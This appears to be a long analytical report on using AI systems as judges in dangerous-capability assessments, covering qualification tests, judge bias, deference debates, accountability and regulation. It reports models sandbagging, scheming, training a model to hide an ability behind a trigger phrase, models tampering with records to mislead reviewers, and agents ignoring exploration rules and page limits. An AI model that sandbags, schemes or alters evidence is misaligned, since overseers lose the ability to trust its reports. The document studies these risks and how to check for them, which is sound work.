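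Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit in programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that faster coding can raise researchers' output only so far if the rest of their work is a strict bottleneck, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A bottleneck isn't always strict, because people can sometimes rearrange their work around it. For example, assessors might reuse one threat model for several versions of the same AI model, and so spend fewer hours of judgment on each.

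Current evidence supports the general argument better than it supports a share of 20%. Anthropic's index can't provide that share, because it covers all AI research and rates how much of each task AI performs rather than the hours people spend. If the same 26% applied to the hours in an assessment, and work at AL4 took no human time, 74 of the 100 hours would remain and output would rise by only 35%. Work at AL3 would save more time, but the index doesn't show how much. The remaining hours also aren't all judgment, since many may go to routine work that nobody has automated yet.

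The monitoring figures seem to suggest a much smaller share, since only about 50 cases a week reach a person. But that number might reflect how many cases the staff have time to read, which would make it a poor measure of how many need human judgment. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests a much larger share, though few assessments are that ambitious. Its researchers needed weeks of discussion with staff, and they changed their view of what might limit further progress several times as they received more detailed information.

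The share of hours spent on judgment probably also changes as models improve. By Opus 4.6, Anthropic could no longer use automated tests to determine whether a model was below the threshold for automated research, and the company said that future evaluations might have to rely more on expert judgment. A routine comparison between two versions of a weak model might need 5 hours of judgment in every 100, while assessing the first model to come close to a threshold might need 50 or more. Assessors could measure the share by recording their hours at each step, listing time spent interpreting results separately from time spent repairing the software that produced them.

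Experts could reduce the share of the work left to people by writing their judgment into rules beforehand. If they spend 400 hours writing rules that save 15 of the 20 hours of judgment in each assessment, they recover their time after 27 assessments. This would save a lot of time for a company that runs hundreds of similar tests, but a company that has to rewrite the rules for every new model might never recover the time it spent on them.

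If the number of assessments rises tenfold and the company doesn't add staff time, its staff will have the same 100 hours for work that needs 200. They can spend 10 hours of judgment on each assessment instead of 20, or accept more of the AI systems' verdicts without checking them. Anthropic's staff were working under time pressure when they let Opus 4.6 help repair its own tests, and a team under such pressure may delegate judgments that nobody had decided to hand over.

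## Testing whether an AI system can make these judgments

A team that accepts an AI system's verdicts because it has no time to check them is assuming that the system judges well. It could test that assumption beforehand on cases whose correct verdicts it already knows. The team would have to test the three judgments separately, because a system that spots weak elicitation may still be poor at comparing a biology trial's results with a threshold. It would also have to test the exact version and instructions it plans to use, and repeat the tests whenever either changes.

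### How to qualify an AI judge

One kind of test uses past assessments whose outcome is now known. The AI system gets only the information the team had when it decided to stop testing, and judges whether the team should have stopped. OpenAI's first ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol would make a good case, since changing two settings later almost tripled it. But because that result is public, a newer model may have learned the outcome in training. Assessors therefore need cases that are unpublished or more recent than the system's training data. Past cases are also better at showing that a team stopped too early than that it was right to stop. If somebody later doubles a score, the team stopped too early, but a score may also stand because nobody tried to raise it.

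Researchers can create more test cases by planting faults in copies of sound assessments, such as removing a tool the model needed, swapping two entries in the answer key, or cutting the last three weeks of elicitation. The AI judge should see damaged and undamaged files mixed together, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Researchers can also train a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. Since they know the model has the ability, they can test whether the judge accepts the conclusion of a team that never found the phrase and ruled the ability out. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so human reviewers should review the same files for comparison.

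When nobody knows the answer, assessors can give the same file to the AI judge and to several experts who each work alone, then check whether the AI judge differs from the experts more than they differ from one another. One expert isn't enough, because if she and the AI judge disagree, nobody can tell which of them is wrong. Good reviewers often disagree. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. An AI judge that disagreed with one committee that often would be doing about as well as the other committee. Even an AI judge that does as well as the experts may be wrong, because experts can share a mistake or, as in Anthropic's staff survey, be asked a question that doesn't bring out their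 doubts.

Finally, the AI judge should state probabilities, as experts do in a survey, including some for events whose outcomes will soon be known. For example, it could estimate the chance that an outside team will raise a model's score by ten points within a week, and the assessors could then hire the team to see whether it succeeds.

These methods suit the three decisions to different degrees.

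| Decision | Cases with a known answer | What can stand in for one elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model pushed hard enough? | Scores that somebody later beat by a wide margin; models trained to hide an ability | Experts' forecasts of what another month of work would add |
| Is the model above the threshold? | Models far above or far below it | Separate verdicts from a panel; pairs of files that differ in one fact |
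| What should the developer do? | Files with a planted omission or error in the reasoning | A check that the recommendation follows from values that people have set |

The question of whether assessors pushed a model hard enough has a factual answer, because it depends on what a certain user could achieve, though assessors may learn the answer late or never. When a result is close, there is no such answer to whether the model can "significantly help" a novice. Assessors can still test whether an AI judge reasons consistently by giving it two files that differ in only one fact. If novices with the model succeed 40% of the time in one file and 15% in the other, the judge should give a higher probability that the model significantly helps in the first. If only the developer's name differs, the probability should stay the same. A judge that fails these checks is unreliable, whatever the right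 answer is.

The recommendation on whether to release a model is the hardest judgment to test, because a developer that releases a model never learns what would have happened if it had held the model back. The recommendation also depends on how much weight to give possible deaths compared with a delayed release, and no outcome can show that a weight was wrong. Assessors can give the AI system the weights, check that its recommendation follows from them, and see whether it reports the point at which another option becomes better. They can also remove a route to harm from the evidence it receives and see whether it points out the omission.

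### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose a developer has records of 1,000 assessments, of which 20 contain a serious fault, such as wrongly ruling out a dangerous capability. A judge that always answers "fine" is right 98% of the time but catches none of the 20. Another judge catches 18 of them but also flags 49 of the 980 sound assessments. It is right only 94.9% of the time but is far more useful, because people can re-examine the 67 files it flagged and find the 18 faults. A qualification report should therefore give the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

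Measuring the miss rate takes many serious cases. If a judge misses 5% of them, its chance of judging *n* independent cases without a miss is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so an assessor who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5% needs at least 59 serious cases with no misses.

| Serious cases, none missed | Miss rates the test excludes with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
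| 5 | Above 45% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 59 | Above 5% |
| 299 | Above 1% |

A single miss raises the number of cases needed from 59 to 93. If 20 assessments in 1,000 have a serious fault, a company would have to collect almost 3,000 assessments to find 59 faulty ones. The field has far fewer than 59 cases in which somebody later established that a serious rule-out was wrong.

Planted faults can bring the number of cases to 59, but then the result applies only to faults like the planted ones. Testing a judge on 59 files with the same missing tool shows little more than testing it on one. But no developer has published such a test of its human assessors either. A company that rejects an AI judge for lack of 59 cases should admit that it has no better evidence for trusting its own staff.

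A judge's probabilities can be calibrated without helping people find the faulty assessments. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 assessments have a serious fault. A judge that gives every assessment a 2% chance of a serious fault is calibrated, but its probabilities don't help people choose which ones to check. Another judge gives 40 assessments a 30% chance, and 12 of them have a fault; it gives the other 960 a chance of about 0.8%, and 8 of them do. This judge is also calibrated, and people can use its probabilities to decide which assessments to check first. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and the first judge scores 0.0196 and the second 0.0163. The gap looks small because both judges are nearly right about the many sound assessments.

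The Brier score also adds little penalty for extreme overconfidence that an assessment is sound. If the assessment turns out to have a serious fault, a judge that gave the fault a 5% chance gets a penalty of 0.90, and one that gave it 0.1% gets 1.00. Under the logarithmic score, −ln *p*, the penalties are 3.0 and 6.9. Assessors most want to avoid overconfident rule-outs, so they should probably use the logarithmic score.

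### What studies of AI judges have found

AI judges can give consistent results on the same evidence and still be unreliable. In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) had AI judges rate the engineering of 30 publicly available AI agents on 40 points, such as whether an agent can keep running without limit. Fixed rules then turned each agent's ratings into one of eight levels. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 stayed the same.

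The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because 17 of the agents had received the same level and 12 had received none for lack of evidence, so the results had little room to vary. The lower figure matters more for a capability assessment, because somebody has to choose which transcripts and scores go into the file and may partly determine the verdict by doing so. A qualification test should therefore repeat the same assessment with several selections of evidence. It should also include files with a crucial part missing, to see whether the judge declines to give a verdict.

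How well an AI system does on one task predicts little about how well it will do on another. Naik and colleagues summarize a study that compared AI systems with people on ten tasks that involved labeling software. On some tasks, the AI systems agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another, but on others they agreed much less well. In another study they cite, AI systems' judgments of whether code was correct agreed only weakly with the results of running it.

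In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models choose the better of two answers, and showed each pair in both orders. The models picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed. Random inconsistency could not produce a rate above 50%, so the models were partly responding to position. Two human experts agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs. On those 266 pairs, the panel of models matched the experts 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 42.1% of the time. These were older and fairly small models, such as Llama 3.1, and current ones may do much better. Any assessor can run the same test in an afternoon by reversing the order of the evidence and counting how many verdicts change.

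Kirgis and colleagues tested judgment on longer and less defined work. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. For each question it had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and enough computing power for real experiments. The agents did the engineering, including reading the literature, repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. But when one author from each original paper graded the agents' work as a conference reviewer would, both rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when the researchers repeated the experiment on one of the questions.

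The agents made mistakes that would be serious in a capability assessment. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their own reviews still rated the papers below the standard for acceptance. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". An assessor who reasoned this way would conclude that a model lacked an ability after trying only a handful of prompts.

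The agents could also ask for reviews from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, a role closer to that of an AI judge. In fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors raised later. But it listed the worst faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. The researchers could not establish how accurate the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A test needs good papers as well as bad ones to detect such a reviewer, which makes the opposite error to the judge that always answers "fine".

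Two research questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with more papers and newer models, whose judgment may be better. For now, the results are a reason to test judgment separately from engineering, since a developer that saw only the hundreds of successful experiments would have greatly overestimated the agents.

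The human forecasts in the same study were mixed. Before the study began, twelve of the researchers' collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of eleven wrongly expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

AI systems might eventually make such forecasts better than people. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests that developers could make AI systems better calibrated than people by training them to adjust their estimates by the right amount when they see new evidence. This is a hope about future training. Even a system with an excellent record of forecasting elections would need to be tested separately on capability assessments, because there are thousands of past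 election questions with clear answers but very few about dangerous capabilities.

### Judging itself, a relative or a successor

A developer's most convenient judge is usually one of its own models. When Anthropic checked for sandbagging, it had an older Claude model grade a newer one. Several studies have examined whether a judge favors its own answers or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure accurately, because when a strong model prefers its own answers, they may be the correct ones.

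Awuni and colleagues separate a judge's bias toward its own model family from the quality of that family's answers by comparing it with judges from other families. On average, their Qwen judge preferred Qwen answers 62% of the time. Judges from the other three families preferred the same answers 54% of the time, because the answers were good, so the Qwen judge's bias was about 8 percentage points. A simpler comparison, with the 46% of the time that the Qwen judge preferred other families' answers, would put the bias at 16 points. For Yi, a weaker family, the simple comparison shows no bias, while the corrected one again shows about 8 points. The average over the four families was 6.7 points.

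Familiarity may partly explain the preference. Text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

Newer models gave a different result when they had no writing to recognize. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The same models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. When they didn't know who had made a selection, no preference for their own remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two models that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores. When the selections were labeled, the judges gave an average of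 4.9 to those labeled as their own and 4.5 to those labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

This suggests that assessors should hide the name of the model they are testing, but that may not be enough. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges of medical answers preferred their own even after accounting for the order of the answers and how generously each judge scored. The preference weakened slightly when the researchers revealed which model had written each answer. The judges may have been responding to familiar wording in the medical answers, which would remain even with the names removed. The story selections, by contrast, contained no wording of the model's own.

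The bias also varies among developers' models. According to *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that one older model tended to favor its successors. An assessor should therefore measure each judge's bias rather than assume a standard correction.

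None of these experiments had a judge decide whether a related model was dangerous, and the preference could bias that verdict in either direction. A judge that overrates a related model's answers in a test of biological knowledge makes the model look more capable, which may cause a false alarm. A judge that is equally lenient when looking for deception or sabotage may miss real misconduct.

Shared blind spots may be a bigger problem than favoritism. When reviewing the elicitation, a model that can't think of a better scaffold will also fail to notice that somebody should have tried one. An older model judging its successor may not recognize the strategies the successor uses.

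As with repeated tests, adding another reviewer helps much less when both tend to miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of serious faults. If their misses are independent, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. But if one misses 60% of the faults that the other misses, together they miss 6%.

Assessors can measure this overlap with fewer cases than they need to establish a low miss rate. If two reviewers each miss about 10 of 100 planted faults, and their errors are independent, they would miss six or more of the same faults in fewer than one in 6,000 trials. A different developer's model may share fewer errors, though it may have learned from much of the same text. People's errors can also overlap with an AI system's, especially if they read its summary before they look at the evidence.

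A model with a stake in the verdict could make the overlap worse by tampering with its records, which would mislead every reviewer who relied on them. Anthropic notes that AI systems widely used within an AI company may be able to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It says that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, analyses of the threats those systems pose should meet "very high evidentiary standards". This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it has not promised to follow if other companies don't.

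The policy does not list particular checks. At a minimum, people should be able to recompute a sample of the main results from raw records that no AI system could have altered. They should also know which model produced each piece of evidence and whether that model is connected to the one being assessed. They could test these checks by having a colleague tamper with some records and seeing whether anyone notices. If the only evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability comes from the model itself or a closely related one, the accurate conclusion is "cannot rule out".

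### The case for deferring to AI judgment

Some researchers think people will have to hand over these judgments anyway. Redwood Research argues that as AI systems improve, it will become less competitive and less feasible not to defer to them on more and more decisions. AI systems only as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. If they carried out a year's research in two weeks, a person might still formally approve the safety analysis at the end but understand too little of it to catch mistakes.

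An AI judge would also be easier to study than a person. Assessors can give the same version of an AI system the same file a hundred times, changing one fact each time or removing information to see how its conclusion changes, but a human expert would remember the file. People also get tired, worry about their colleagues' opinions, and work for companies that want to release their products. Redwood Research adds that well-regarded safety researchers disagree strongly with one another, so an AI system does not have to settle every dispute to judge as well as they do.

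The group mostly uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks and choosing a strategy. It also discusses deferring to them on only some tasks, which is more relevant to capability assessment. The group warns that a hurried handover would be hugely risky and would prefer more time for safety work. If a handover happens, it favors using systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme (pursue their own aims while pretending to cooperate).

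The main objection is that people can't train or choose an AI system to judge questions well if they judge those questions poorly themselves. In an online debate, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a critic imagines a foundation that wants an AI system to tell it when its views about AI are wrong. The foundation's panel keeps awarding prizes to essays that reassure the panel, so a system trained on its choices would learn to do the same. Similarly, an AI judge trained on a company's past release decisions might learn which arguments the company's executives accept.

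The proposal's author replies that developers should train the system to imitate how careful people improve their opinions when they get new evidence, rather than to repeat people's present opinions, so that after enough work it reaches conclusions its trainers could not have reached. He would trust such a system if it looked very competent and safe, was not seriously faking its good behavior, and seemed likely to stay that way. He says the system should do at least as well as people would with much more time. Assessors can test some of these conditions much better than others.

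**Competence.** The qualification tests cover this condition, but only for cases in which people can learn the answer. Redwood Research acknowledges that the tests would have to show that good performance carries over to work nobody could have checked. Assessors can partly test this with questions that people can answer, but only with a lot of work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, researchers could judge the agents' work closely because they had spent months on the same questions. If an AI judge did as well on such questions as on easy ones, that would be some evidence that its skill extends to work people can't check. No current study shows this for capability assessment.

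Good answers in a test don't establish that a system is honest, because a scheming system would also answer well. Redwood Research largely assumes that somebody has solved this problem separately. In the *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* debate, the proposer suggests training a model against one method of detecting deception and then checking it with another. A critic answers that developers usually won't know whether they removed the deception or only the sign of it. The suggestion works only if the second method detects something different and isn't used in training. Since frontier models can often recognize tests, and Anthropic concedes that its models could sandbag, developers can't currently show that both conditions hold.

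**Stability.** The author gives an example of how trust might extend to longer work. It starts with a model that imitates an expert working for three months. Copies of that model build and check a model that does six months' work, and so on up to decades. One objection is that some work has to happen in sequence, so ten people with three months each can't always replace one person with six. The author concedes that the scheme is probably far from the best. Capability assessment requires trust over much shorter periods, because a developer can start a fresh copy of the same judge for each assessment and use it for only a few weeks. Even a few weeks is longer than current agents have shown they can manage. In six days, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ignored rules about how long to explore and exceeded the conference's page limit.

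Assessors could test whether an AI judge does at least as well as people by dividing a set of files with planted faults among experts working alone, the AI judge working alone, and experts working with it. To decide whether it still needs the experts, a developer would have to compare the AI judge alone with the two together, because experts who miss more faults overall may still catch some that the AI judge misses. Suppose the AI judge misses 10% of serious faults and a human expert misses 20%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 2%, while two AI judges with the overlap in the earlier example miss 6%. The human is then a more valuable second reviewer than another AI judge, despite being less accurate, provided that she reaches her own verdict before she sees the AI judge's.

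## Who answers for the decision

An AI judge would sometimes be wrong even if it missed fewer faults than any human expert, and people harmed by its mistakes would want someone to answer for them. To be fully accountable for a decision, a person must have a duty to explain it and be someone who could face consequences for it. They must also have known the relevant facts, or been able to find them out, and have had enough control to decide differently.

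Suppose an AI judge wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold for biological weapons, and the company releases the model. The judge had the evidence and can produce an explanation, although a model's account of its own reasoning may leave out what led to the verdict. But Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots*, an article on autonomous weapons, that nobody can hold a machine responsible, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. The company could delete the judge, but that would be more like recalling a faulty product than punishing a culprit. Sparrow's argument would need revisiting if AI systems turned out to be able to suffer.

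### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) described the resulting problem in *The responsibility gap*. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because that party can predict and control it. When a machine learns from experience, its makers can no longer predict its behavior, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame them. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

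His argument partly fits the AI judge, since nobody at the company could have foreseen that particular error. But somebody chose to rely on the judge. An executive who used an untested one is to blame for that choice, just as a hospital that hires an unqualified surgeon is to blame even though it can't know which patient will suffer.

Blame is harder to assign when a company tests its AI judge on hundreds of planted faults, finds that it misses 5% and that the company's own staff miss more, and then releases a dangerous model because of a fault the judge missed. Possibly nobody did anything wrong, but the law can still make the company compensate the victims, as it does for some defective products.

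Philosophers disagree about how much it matters if no one can be held responsible for an AI system's decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, separate the lack of anyone to blame from other gaps, such as officials being unable to explain a decision to the public. Either gap can exist without the other, as when a company dismisses someone over a decision but doesn't explain it. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with the new technology. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, welcomes some gaps because certain choices are wrong whatever one decides, and handing them to a machine spares people a burden. Choosing between risking deaths and withholding a medical advance may be such a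 choice. Handing it to a machine would relieve the executive, but the public would bear the risk and lose the person it could question.

### The person nearest the accident

Companies can fill the gap by assigning a person to approve what the machine does, but that person may be blamed for something they barely controlled. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's cases a human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

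One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The valve was stuck open, and they cut the flow of cooling water. Investigators found faults in the training, the procedures and the design of the control room, yet the operators' mistakes became a large part of the public explanation. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions.

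An assessor who has half an hour to approve an AI system's 250-page risk report is in a similar position. If the report is wrong, her signature makes her the obvious person to blame, and the managers who gave her half an hour may escape attention, in which case her signature reduces accountability. The threat of blame does give her a reason to refuse to sign, if she can refuse without losing her job and can tell which reports to refuse.

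### Answering for a judgment without making it

People often answer for judgments they did not make, as a hospital director does for diagnoses made by the hospital's doctors. So even if somebody must answer for an assessment and an AI system can't, a person may not have to make the judgment. An executive could answer for an AI judge in much the same way if she chose it, had good evidence of how often it errs, could suspend it, and had to defend the arrangement to a regulator. She would then judge the AI judge's reliability rather than each model.

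The duty to explain is hard to meet under this arrangement. The hospital director can ask a doctor why she made a diagnosis. If an AI judge's stated reasons are unreliable, the executive can point only to its record. A record is sometimes enough, since a doctor can justify acting on a blood test by its known error rate without understanding the chemistry. But no AI judge yet has a comparable record in capability assessment, so an executive who relied on one today could not adequately explain her decision. Further tests might supply the missing evidence of competence.

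How much weight to give possible deaths is a choice of values, which better tests would not settle. People at risk can reasonably want that choice made by someone they can question and replace. This is a good reason to keep the choice with people, though it gives little reason to have them read the test transcripts. It also favors having regulators make the choice rather than executives, since the public can't vote out a chief executive.

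A person can be accountable without doing the work if she can check it or has sound evidence that someone else can. Otherwise, her signature meets only the formal requirement.

### Trusting the machine too much

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in public services. He found that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that they follow wrong advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts the algorithm. By that standard, a developer that cites human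 review in its safety case should have to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

Experienced professionals also defer to bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had made wrong on purpose. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. The radiologists might have made some of these errors without the suggestions, but the drop in accuracy is very large.

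If capability assessors were as suggestible, human review would add much less protection than it seems to. In the previous section's example, an AI judge missed 10% of serious faults and a human working independently missed 20%, so together they missed 2%. If the human saw the judge's verdict first and caught only 45% of the faults the judge had missed, together they would miss 5.5%. Nobody has measured this for capability assessors, whose work is slower and who may expect the AI system to be wrong more often.

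Involving a person can even make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI system and to hurt when they were worse. A company whose AI judge is better than its staff therefore shouldn't let one assessor overrule the judge on instinct, but her disagreement could trigger a second investigation.

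Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong advice if the software made them think first, for example by having them answer before they saw the advice. Adding an explanation to the advice helped less. Participants disliked the designs that worked best, and a developer in a hurry would probably be tempted to remove them.

### Losing the skill to check

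Assessors may also get worse at checking as they do less of the work themselves. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases, the ones the machine can't handle, while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) reported a possible example in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI systems that point out growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the systems and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop, but the doctors were experienced and the comparison covered only a few months.

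Capability assessors may lose their skills faster because the models they study change every few months. Someone who last read transcripts two years ago may not recognize how a current model avoids a task. New staff may never learn to tell a stuck model from one whose scaffold is broken.

Assessors could keep in practice by doing one assessment in ten entirely by hand, before seeing the AI system's version. If AI systems normally save 80 of the 100 hours in an assessment, this would raise the average staff time per assessment from 20 hours to 28. Output per person would then be about 3.6 times what it was before automation, instead of 5 times. By comparing the two versions, the company would also learn how often its staff and its AI systems disagree.

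### Signs that a sign-off is real

An outsider can't see how carefully someone thought before signing, but can ask for records that are hard to produce without doing the work.

| Sign | What to ask for | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | The hours the signatory spent on the file | She may have read only summaries |
| Access to raw evidence | A log of the transcripts and records she opened | She may not have understood them |
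| Recorded reasons | Her own account of the weakest point in the case and what would change her mind | An AI system may have written it |
| Past reversals | How often she has rejected or changed a recommendation | She may have changed only minor points |
| Power to stop a release | A case in which she used it, and what happened to her afterwards | The company may have tolerated it only because little was at stake |

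Arithmetic can show that someone signed off on a report without having time to read it. A 250-page report with 400 words on each page would take nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that speed, someone who signed after half an hour could have read at most 7.5% of it, even if they spent no time on the transcripts.

Reversals need more careful interpretation, since a signatory who approves every report may have received only sound ones. Suppose 5% of reports contain a serious fault and she would catch 80% of the faulty ones. She should then reject about 4% of reports, and the chance that she would approve 60 in a row is about 9%, so 60 approvals would be suspicious but far from conclusive. The company could find out much sooner whether she catches faults by including five reports with planted faults without telling her. Someone who catches 80% of faulty reports would miss all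 five only once in about 3,000 trials.

When a person answers for a release decision, her reasons are most useful if she writes them down before anyone knows the outcome and before she reads the AI system's recommendation. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell whether she reached the same conclusion on her own or merely accepted the system's. She also needs the power to stop the release, because without it she can't act on anything she finds.

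### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their most serious risks. A company can show that it complies by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety and security chapter requires companies to assign responsibility for these risks at every level, including the board and senior executives. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run the business activities that create the risk, such as research or product development.

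The Code also requires the company to justify its decision to proceed in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and describe how the company made the decision. The company must normally bring in independent outside evaluators as well, though there are exceptions, such as when it has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

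California's SB 53 (2025) places its duties on the company and doesn't require a named officer to certify an assessment. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments before deployment or extensive internal use, and how it uses third parties. It must then follow the framework. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments and disclose how far third parties took part. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it has a defense if a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. SB 53 also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger, which gives some protection to an assessor who disagrees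 with her company.

Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a person to make the judgment. The Code comes closer, since it requires evaluation teams with suitable expertise, but it doesn't specify which parts of the work those people must do themselves. The EU's AI Act is stricter about certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. It generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. No similar rule applies to a conclusion that a model can't help build a biological weapon. A developer could therefore have an AI system write the assessment and still comply, as long as the company accepts responsibility for it. If the assessment was wrong, a California court might have to decide whether relying on an AI system's verdict was reasonable.

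Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own procedures could approve an assessment that reached the wrong conclusion, so the value of these audits will depend on whether auditors examine the underlying evidence themselves.

When a company fails in these duties, the consequences fall mainly on the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. A lawsuit against a company can cover decisions that no single signatory made, which partly addresses Elish's worry. But the company can pay a settlement while the people who made the decisions lose nothing.

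### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026, developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, an arrangement called embedded evaluation. Before then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators can also examine evidence that a company can't safely publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

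Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that outside evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" and that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility".

METR's team at Anthropic has the widest access so far. NDTV describes the terms in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms of three of these arrangements differ a good deal.

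| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto for Anthropic; it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
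| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions and nothing about unreleased models may appear |

OpenAI's assessors will mostly study whether its models misbehave and whether its safeguards would catch the misbehavior. They will not directly check a conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability. At Anthropic, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. This review comes closest to checking such a conclusion about biological weapons, but SecureBio has the lowest of three levels of access and the weakest publication rights, since it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic told SecureBio it would consider expanding those rights afterwards.

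#### Access

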